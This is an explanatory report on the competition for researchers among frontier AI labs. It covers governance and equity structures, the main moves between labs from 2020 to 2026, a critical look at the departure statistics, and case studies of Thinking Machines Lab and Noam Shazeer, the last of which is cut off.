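# Employee departures and competition for researchers among frontier AI labs

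## What are frontier AI labs, and why do a few researchers matter so much to them?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Two younger start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, recruit from the same pool. All of them need enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data, which they can mostly buy with enough money. They also need researchers who have trained large models before, but these researchers are scarce. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the shortage gives the best researchers great leverage over their employers, and that in 2025 it pushed pay for a select few into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

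That leverage is informal, unlike legal control, which is the formal right to make decisions, such as a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back in the job five days later. Who holds legal control varies a good deal between labs, so an employee who wants to change a decision has to deal with different people at each one.

### Who owns and controls the labs

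OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights and depends little on the size of the Foundation's shareholding, which was 26 percent at the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft's, and had fallen to about 22.5 percent by 2026. The Foundation can also veto new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Its independence from the Group is less clear, because as of April 2026 all but one of its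 directors also sat on the Group's board, including Altman, the chief executive.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. A company must file a disclosure document with the regulator before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
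| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
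| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' single share is enough to decide the other three seats (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the company but have no say in either set of seats. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

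The trust's directors can formally outvote everyone else on the board, but their majority has been less secure in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted only three trust-elected directors in early October, because one of the four seats was vacant, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could also end the trust, according to a legal critique of both companies reported by Fortune (2026).

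The class of stock for employees is the oddest part of the design and the most interesting for a study of employee power. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a long review of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, presumably through this class. If he is right, Anthropic's staff hold a small piece of legal control because they are staff, but they can use it only alongside the founders.

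Control is simpler at the larger technology companies. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management, and his researchers have no separate board to appeal to. Meta is similar. Mark Zuckerberg owns a modest fraction of the company but holds a clear majority of the votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him even if they all vote together.

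xAI is the lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX itself went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An xAI researcher therefore now works for a listed rocket company, with Musk in charge as before.

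Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are private, and outsiders know much less about them. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, runs Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines as a public benefit corporation. According to press reports in 2025, her vote on its board outweighed all the others combined.

### What a leading researcher does

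A large language model is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training first adjusts those numbers to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents, and later to make it do useful work. A big training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Even a rich lab can afford only a few runs of that size, so its researchers have to settle most of the design in advance, using much smaller models.

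Researchers usually train a series of small models, changing one thing at a time, and plot how the error falls as the models grow. They then extend the curve to the size they care about and choose the design that looks best there. But some improvements at small scale shrink or reverse at large scale, so researchers have to judge which results to trust, and a wrong judgement can waste a large training run.

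A small oversight in research can be costly, as an example from when labs still published such work shows. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published results suggesting that a lab with more computing power should spend most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on more text. Much of the field followed that advice. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models to check it and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The results differed partly because of the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a model is adjusted at each stage of training. The earlier work had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of its predecessor Gopher, on about four times as much text. Chinchilla took the same computing power to train as Gopher and performed better.

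Once a training run has started, researchers have to watch for problems and fix them. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the team went back to a saved copy from roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This worked, but the team could not fully explain why. They suspected bad data, but the same batches caused no jump when fed to a different saved copy. Experienced researchers know many fixes like this. They also have a sense of when an odd-looking error curve will return to normal and when to stop the run before it wastes another million dollars.

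Much of this is what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser from published designs. He found that the only ones to succeed had dealt directly with people who already had a working laser. If training models is similar, a lab that lacks a skill can often get it faster by hiring someone who has it than by rediscovering it through failed runs.

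Some of what researchers know can easily be written down, however. The Chinchilla result can be stated in one sentence, and anybody could use it once DeepMind had published it. Labs now keep most findings of that kind to themselves, so a new hire may bring trained judgment and a few very valuable facts, including what a rival has tried without success. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the two an employer is paying for.

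It is also hard to say how much any one person matters. Large teams train frontier models, and the 2024 paper on Meta's Llama 3 models named more than 500 contributors. High pay is imperfect evidence of a researcher's importance, because a lab may bid for someone partly to keep them from a competitor. The argument that a few people matter a great deal rests mostly on how much training costs. If one person's judgement makes a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars even slightly more likely to succeed, a very large salary can pay for itself.

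### How the labs pay people

Pay at a frontier lab consists of salary, a cash bonus and equity (company shares or rights to shares). For senior researchers, equity is usually the largest part by far. Its two common forms are stock units and options. A stock unit is a promise to hand over a share at a later date. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so its value comes from any rise in the share price after that day.

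Employees do not get all of this at once. Equity vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule, and many schedules open with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests. Suppose a lab grants a researcher 4,800 shares, worth $50 each, over four years with a one-year cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. After twelve months she owns 1,200 shares, and she gains 100 more each month after that. If she leaves after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 shares and forfeits 1,800. If the share price has tripled to $150 by then, the forfeited shares are worth $270,000, more than the $240,000 the whole grant was worth when she joined. A rising share price can therefore increase the cost of leaving even as the number of unvested shares falls, and a rival that wants to hire her has to make up for what she would forfeit.

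Holders of shares in a private company also generally cannot sell them without the company's consent, so someone can be worth millions on paper and still struggle to buy a house. Companies usually address this with a tender offer, in which they let staff sell some of their shares to investors at a set price within a short window. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way. The company decides whether to hold a tender offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so it keeps some influence over people even after their equity has vested.

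A stock market listing takes most of that discretion away, though seldom all at once. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. At the offer price of $83, each option was worth about $80 on average. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees. That is about $44 million per employee, but the average is misleading, because an outside estimate cited by Cameron found that at most 2,800 of them held more than $10 million. The wealth is also volatile,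 as the shares fell by a fifth between opening at $111.50 and closing the following day at $88.91.

Once a company is listed, employees can sell their vested shares, so they have less need to leave for money but can much more easily afford to leave for any other reason. Of their shares, only the unvested ones still give them a reason to stay. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so for now its employees still depend on tender offers to sell their shares.

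### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it by argument, petition or protest, which he called voice. People can leave without explaining why, but then managers learn little about what went wrong. Voice gives managers more information, but it takes more effort and they can ignore it. Complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could go elsewhere, so their influence depends heavily on their outside option, the best alternative they have if they quit. For this reason, a credible threat to leave belongs with exit, even if nobody leaves.

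Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. He had watched the Nigerian railways keep performing badly even as they lost traffic to lorries. He came to think that the competition had made matters worse, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to the roads, leaving the railways with those who would not complain. The same could happen in a lab if the researchers most worried about its conduct also have the best offers from its rivals.

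## Who has moved where, and how reliable are the counts?

Since the end of 2020, researchers have been leaving frontier labs to join or start rivals. News reports name most of the prominent people involved. Nobody outside the labs knows how many others have moved, because the labs rarely publish figures on departures and outsiders have to estimate them from public profiles.

### The main moves, 2020 to 2026

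Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and he and several colleagues who left around the same time founded Anthropic in 2021. They reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led OpenAI's influential 2020 work on model size, and Tom Brown, first author on the paper about GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. OpenAI lost several of the people who knew most about training large models, and they became its competitors.

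Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. Jan Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same week and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, left for Anthropic in August. Mira Murati resigned in September, on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research. Nolan reports that Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI by the time she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Schulman left Anthropic that month, after half a year, and went to work for her.

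Meta did most of the hiring in mid-2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was staffing a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Meta had hired at least seven people from OpenAI by early August. They included Shengjia Zhao, who became the unit's chief scientist, and all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office (Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai). Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Amodei said that Meta had tried just as hard to recruit from Anthropic and had hired far fewer people there, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

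Researchers sometimes return to a lab they left, as Andrew Tulloch did. He worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then helped found Thinking Machines, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In 2025 he turned Meta down, but rejoined it a few months later. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving again, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

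Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph was leaving again by June, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, and joined Google in August. Metz went to Meta the same month, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

xAI lost its founding team over about two years. Elon Musk had started the company with eleven co-founders. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024, and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025 to start an investment firm. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in the same week of February 2026, soon after the merger with SpaceX. By April none of the eleven remained, according to TensorFeed, a small AI news site.

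Google DeepMind suffered its heaviest losses in the summer of 2026. On June 18 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, announced he was joining OpenAI. He was an author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had paid more than $2 billion in 2024 to bring him and part of his team back from his start-up, Character.AI. A day later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, said he was going to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Google's losses, notes that Anthropic had also recruited Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in May.

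*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August after 27 years to launch a start-up, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis said he would hand day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chairman. The article also reports that David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier, after nearly 13 years, to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding.

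Anthropic also lost people that autumn. Cat Wu, who led product for its coding tool Claude Code, left on October 30 and within a week had joined OpenAI to manage its core products. Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, who had worked on Claude's agent features and its desktop version, left within the same two weeks, when the company had not yet listed on the stock market, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*. Wu had left Anthropic once before, in July 2025, for the maker of a rival coding tool, and returned about two weeks later.

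### Who does the counting

Even for well-known researchers, the totals differ. Keenable, which compiles lists automatically from news coverage, has published at least three lists of moves between frontier labs since January 2025. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* contains 41 moves, *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* contains 48, and *frontier lab talent flows* contains 50. The list of 41 has thirteen researchers arriving at Meta in June 2025, while the list of 50 has eleven moves between all the labs that month and another fifteen in July. The totals differ partly because a move can be dated from a rumour, an announcement or a first day at work. Lists of this kind also leave out nearly all researchers, because few are well known enough to make the news.

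Zeki Data, a British company that sells data on technical workers, covers far more people. Its August 2026 analysis, which Nolan reports, uses public information to track 20,900 research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff at ten companies. It leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, so Dean may not count as a departure, and Wu almost certainly does not. Because some people share little about themselves online, the analysis may also undercount the staff it is meant to include.

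Zeki found that DeepMind hired about twelve of these people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki compiled its data at least a month before that last quarter ended. By its count, Meta hired 3 for each one who left in 2025, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of hires for these roles in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

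The other much-quoted figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that keeps a large database of workers, partly to help the companies it invests in recruit. In its State of Tech Talent Report, SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of each lab's hires who were still there two years later. It was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

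Neither firm has an obvious reason to favour one lab over another, but both gain when newspapers repeat their numbers, and newspapers repeat striking ratios more often. In a press release, Zeki Data (2025) described its data as the most accurate of its kind ever created.

SignalFire's newer edition (2026) examines what kinds of staff the labs employ, but does not update the retention rates or the flows between labs. It finds that the labs increasingly resemble large technology companies. People in recruitment and human resources make up 9.2 percent of their staff, a higher share than at the technology giants. Sales hiring has also risen sharply at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an analysis of job advertisements by Denain and Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI. A lab's overall retention rate therefore becomes a poorer measure of how well it retains researchers each year, and the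 best-known rates are now more than a year and a half old.

### How the same numbers can mislead

An arrivals-to-departures ratio depends on hiring as much as on leaving. If a lab hires 1,200 people in one year and 200 in a later year, and loses 100 in each, its ratio falls from 12 to 2 even though departures haven't risen. DeepMind's ratio fell by the same amount. Its departures probably did rise, given the prominent exits of 2026, but the ratio alone can't establish that, and DeepMind was still adding more researchers than it lost.

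DeepMind probably gained specialists in language models and in systems that also handle images or sound, although Nolan reports a net loss. According to Zeki, these specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months and 15.6 percent of those who joined. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, then for every 100 people who left, 19 of them specialists, it hired 200, about 31 of them specialists. The loss is therefore in their share of the staff, unless hiring was much weaker over the year than Zeki's latest quarterly ratio suggests.

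Fast growth also makes a lab's retention look better. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind. A lab that grows from 100 people to 252 in a year has mostly new staff, who have had little time to become unhappy. If their equity has a one-year cliff, they would also forfeit all of it by leaving before the year is up.

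Still, growth probably does not explain the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If a lab grows from 100 people to 252 in a year and hires 22 for each one who leaves, it loses about 7 people. A lab that grows from 100 to 197 and hires 5.7 for each one who leaves loses about 21. These estimates are rough, since the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover only 2025, but a threefold difference is large.

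More worryingly, SignalFire measured nearly the same thing and got very different numbers. In mid-2025 it compared how many engineers had joined and left each company over a year. According to OODA Loop, a news digest, SignalFire found 2.68 arrivals per departure at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google.

| Lab | Kept after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per leaver, year to mid-2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) |
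| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

The two sets of ratios rank the companies in the same order, but for Anthropic they differ by a factor of eight. Different job definitions and dates may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. If Anthropic had grown at the rate Zeki gives while hiring only 2.68 people per leaver, it would have lost about 90 people in a year for every 100 it started with, and SignalFire's own retention rate rules that out. Either the two firms are counting very different groups of people, or at least one of them is recording many moves incorrectly.

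DeepMind ranks second on retention but last on both ratios, so its standing depends on which measure a writer picks. A large lab that grows slowly can keep most of its people and still hire few for each one who leaves. Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions even from the same figures. The article that OODA Loop summarised emphasised Anthropic's advantage in retention, while Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) ranked Meta first, on the grounds that the start-ups were too small and too young to judge.

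Unlike these ratios, retention rates aren't affected by later hiring, but the group of people behind each figure may be small or unusual. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire's Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was tiny. If the group numbered 150, 120 stayed, and three more departures would have lowered Anthropic's rate to DeepMind's.

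SignalFire's 64 percent figure for Meta covers the whole company, including advertising salespeople and recruiters, because it is based on LinkedIn profiles, which do not separate AI staff from other employees. Meta also cut about 20,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Many of the people who left within two years did not choose to go, and few of them were AI researchers.

Some press accounts also changed the definition of Anthropic's 80 percent retention rate. SignalFire had measured employees hired at least two years earlier, but Nolan and Burleigh both described the figure as the rate for employees hired over the last two years. That group would include people hired the previous month, nearly all of whom would still be there, so a high rate would be easier to reach.

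The eight-to-one flow from OpenAI to Anthropic also has to be read in light of each company's size. Suppose 80 of one lab's 2,000 engineers move to a rival, and 10 of the rival's 500 engineers move the other way. The flow is 8 to 1, but 4 percent of the larger lab's engineers moved and 2 percent of the smaller lab's did, so the rate per head is only 2 to 1. OpenAI was much the larger company in 2023 and 2024, and SignalFire does not say that it adjusted for this. The raw flow is still useful for judging how much knowledge reaches a rival, since eighty people carry more than ten, but the rate per head is a better guide to which lab employees prefer.

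Counts that follow a fixed list of names may be the most dependable, because anyone can check them and neither new hiring nor job titles can distort them. The 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind, according to Zeki. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model had 14, and only three still worked at Meta two years later, according to TechRepublic. These lists describe single teams, though, and people who wrote a famous paper get more offers than most of their colleagues.

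### AI workers in the wider economy

Determining whether the frontier labs are unusual requires much larger datasets. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to track AI workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They counted a job as an AI job if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They recorded each move from such a job to another company in the same market, treating the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia as separate markets.

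Hiring of AI workers became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, when the share of moving AI workers who went to the top tenth of recruiting companies rose from 55.8 to 73 percent. Companies that had already hired many AI workers also tended to attract more than their proportional share of new ones. In the United States, a company with twice as many past hires as another could expect just over twice as many new ones, compared with nearly two and a half times as many in Southeast Asia. For other kinds of worker, past hiring brought a slightly less than proportional advantage in all three markets.

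Although a few companies took a growing share of the people, the leading companies changed surprisingly often. The study scored each company on its position in the network, giving a high score to those that recruited from other high-scoring companies. In the United States, 72.6 percent of companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent when the same method was applied to other workers. In Southeast Asia, only 32 percent of the top tenth stayed there. The leaders also seem to have changed among the frontier labs, since Meta was the main destination in 2025 and OpenAI and Anthropic drew more of the prominent moves in 2026.

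When a company's network score rose by one standard deviation, its market value, adjusted for debt and cash, was about 2.3 percent higher the following year, even after the study accounted for the company's number of AI workers, other staff and assets. Companies that suddenly climbed the rankings gained about 10 percent in value over the next few years compared with similar companies that did not, although the estimate is imprecise. The evidence for higher profits was weaker. Li and colleagues accept that the score may not be the cause, because a company with improving prospects attracts both workers and investors.

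The results don't necessarily apply to the frontier labs. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed before 2023, and it includes DeepMind only as part of Alphabet. Most of the people it follows are ordinary AI workers at companies such as Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, and very few have ever trained a frontier model.

The data also stop in 2022 because the database, which runs to 2024, covers job moves less well after 2022. Zeki and SignalFire use their own databases, which may be better. But they also depend on public profiles, which people can take months to update after changing jobs. If their coverage of recent moves is also worse, their counts would be less reliable for the years when competition for researchers was most intense.

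## Why do researchers leave one lab for another?

The evidence on why researchers change labs comes from farewell posts, interviews, leaked memos and anonymous insiders, and nearly all of it concerns well-known people who left. There seems to be no public survey of why researchers changed labs or turned down offers. In 2019 a group of academics surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences about moving between countries, but not about moving between employers.

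Reporters tend to hear the same reasons for researchers' moves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists pay, computing power, influence over what a lab builds, freedom to pursue a favoured technical approach, status and ideology. Earlier in the summer, Axios had also listed a lab's chances of leading the field and whether its leaders would use that position responsibly.

### Pay and computing power

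Much of the financial incentive to move in 2026 came from equity in OpenAI and Anthropic, because both were preparing to go public. If a private lab grants shares at one valuation and goes public at a higher one, a recent recruit gains from the rise and can soon sell. Google and Meta had gone public long before, so their shares probably had less potential to grow in value. But people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic late could not expect to gain as much as early staff, because they received their equity at a much higher valuation.

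Meta's hiring in 2025 is the best evidence that pay changes where people go. Few researchers considered Meta the leading lab in mid-2025, yet it became the main destination for prominent researchers within weeks of offering packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Pay wasn't the only attraction, since Zuckerberg also offered a new unit and plenty of chips. Pay was less effective at keeping people, as several recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

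Researchers care about computing power because they test ideas by training models. The biggest labs don't always offer the most computing power per researcher. Kahn and Goldman (2026) explain in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that established labs have to divide their chips between research, large training runs and customers. A young lab with no customers can use nearly all of its chips for research, but it may struggle to buy enough.

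Suppose a large lab has 100,000 chips and uses 90,000 of them for its customers and main training run. Its 1,000 researchers share the remaining 10,000, or 10 each. A start-up with 2,000 chips and 40 researchers can give each researcher 50. The start-up's researchers can run more small experiments, but they will not find out whether their ideas still work in a very large model. Which lab offers a researcher more depends on the kind of research they do.

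There is little direct evidence that a shortage of chips makes people quit. Jan Leike did complain about a shortage when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, but his main objection was about safety.

### Freedom, influence and mission

A researcher who wants to publish gains little by moving from one frontier lab to another, since all of them now keep their most valuable findings secret. DeepMind's stricter publication rules have frustrated some of its staff, but staff would face similar limits at OpenAI or Anthropic. Freedom to choose a research direction is a more plausible reason to move, and it seems to matter most to people who start companies. Ilya Sutskever has said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, might release no product until it finds a much better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. He could hardly have held back products that way at OpenAI, which had hundreds of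 millions of users.

Researchers with complete freedom in the lab can still lack influence over products, because managers may decline to release their work. Noam Shazeer's first departure from Google, described below, is the clearest example.

It is hard to separate researchers' belief in a lab's mission from their interest in money, particularly at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and many later recruits say they share the concern. But by 2026, joining Anthropic was also one of the most lucrative moves a researcher could make. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei himself has worried that new people are coming for the money and not for the mission. This is more persuasive than most anonymous remarks because it doesn't make Anthropic look better.

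Some of the Anthropic employees who refused Meta's large offers in 2025 may have made more money by staying, and could reasonably have expected to, because they already held equity in a company whose value was rising very fast. Their refusals are therefore weaker evidence of loyalty to a mission than they seem.

### Colleagues, managers and new companies

Researchers often leave in groups. Meta hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office, and two of John Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic. A newly hired researcher knows which former colleagues are good and which are unhappy, and those colleagues are more likely to return the researcher's call than a recruiter's. Axios notes that one major departure can set off others for this reason, and that labs value star researchers partly as recruiters. However, people who leave together may instead have received similar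 offers or had the same complaint, which would look the same from outside.

Departing researchers almost never mention conflict with a manager in their farewell posts, because they want good references and many still hold equity in the company. Outsiders usually learn of a quarrel only when one side talks to the press, so such conflict is probably more common than the public record suggests.

It is easier to see when researchers leave to found a company, because they have to announce it. David Silver, for example, left DeepMind to start his own. But Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argues that founders of AI companies give up sooner than earlier technology founders did, and its main example is Lilian Weng of Thinking Machines Lab. That company has lost people for several of these reasons at once.

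### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. Within roughly a year, four of its six co-founders had left. The first, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta. On January 14, 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early employee. A day later, reports named two more researchers who were leaving, one also for OpenAI.

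The two companies disagreed about why Zoph had left. Mira Murati announced that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with him, and an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said OpenAI had hired him, as Drew reported in The Information. Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct. Simo told hers that the hiring had been in progress for weeks, that Zoph had warned Murati that Monday that he might leave, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Zoph denies that Murati dismissed him over his conduct or performance. He says she fired him because she had learned he was planning to leave (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*).

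Both companies had reasons to prefer their own version. Thinking Machines was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, and investors would worry less about a co-founder it had fired than about one who chose to leave for a rival. OpenAI wanted to show that it had recruited a sought-after researcher rather than someone another company had fired.

The accounts are partly compatible. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, which reproduces part of a Wired report, cites a source who says that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. She could still have known he was considering leaving. A second Wired report, excerpted in Briefly's *Thinking Machines Cofounder's Office Relationship Preceded His Termination*, describes a working relationship that had broken down months earlier, after the company's leaders confronted Zoph over an alleged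 relationship with a colleague. If that is right, the falling-out came before the job offer and may have made him more willing to consider it.

None of this explains why the others left. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money, and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. The researcher was relaying what others had said, and also suspected Simo of trying to spoil Murati's fundraising, which suggests little sympathy for OpenAI. The researcher also mentioned frustration over Thinking Machines' unclear product plans, but thought the company had since dealt with the problem.

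At OpenAI, the three men joined Simo's side of the company, which handled products, instead of reporting to Mark Chen, the head of research. Kahn and Goldman suggest that they may have wanted to build products, which they had little chance to do at Thinking Machines. Zoph's job turned out to be running sales to businesses.

Zoph then left OpenAI by June and Metz by August, which makes money a less complete explanation. If their equity vested over several years, as is usual, they would have forfeited most of it. Unless OpenAI paid them largely in cash or on unusual terms, or a rival made up the loss, the packages that brought them back were not enough to make them stay.

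Weng gave a much more personal reason in July. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that stress and the workload had become more than her health could bear, and that she did not want to be a co-founder in her next job. OpenAI confirmed almost immediately that she was returning to lead a senior research team, whose work includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. The move looked odd because few people would expect a lighter workload at OpenAI, and The Next Web reflected this in its headline, *She left the AI race over her health*.

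Weng's explanation is still plausible. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of the move, points out that in her letter she objected to a founder's open-ended responsibility for the whole company, not to AI research. A co-founder has to worry about investors, hiring and the supply of chips, while a team leader at a large lab can leave most of that to others. Weng's research had also turned towards models that improve themselves, which was close to her new job. OpenAI is unlikely to have arranged such a senior post in a day, so she had probably discussed it before her farewell. Her stated reason can still be true, but she probably also knew of an attractive alternative when she decided to go.

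When Weng left, 13 of the company's 42 founding staff had gone, according to Huxiu. The other 29 had presumably received offers too, and some may have had the same doubts about money, chips and products. Reporters have published very little about why they stayed, so nobody can say whether the people who left had different motives or just better offers.

### Noam Shazeer

Shazeer has left Google twice, and his reasons for leaving the first time are much clearer. He joined in 2000 and by 2021 had helped build LaMDA, a chatbot based on a large language model. Google was slow to turn it into a product, so he left in frustration and founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, who had also worked on LaMDA. Their start-up let the public talk to chatbots, which was close to what Google had been unwilling to do.

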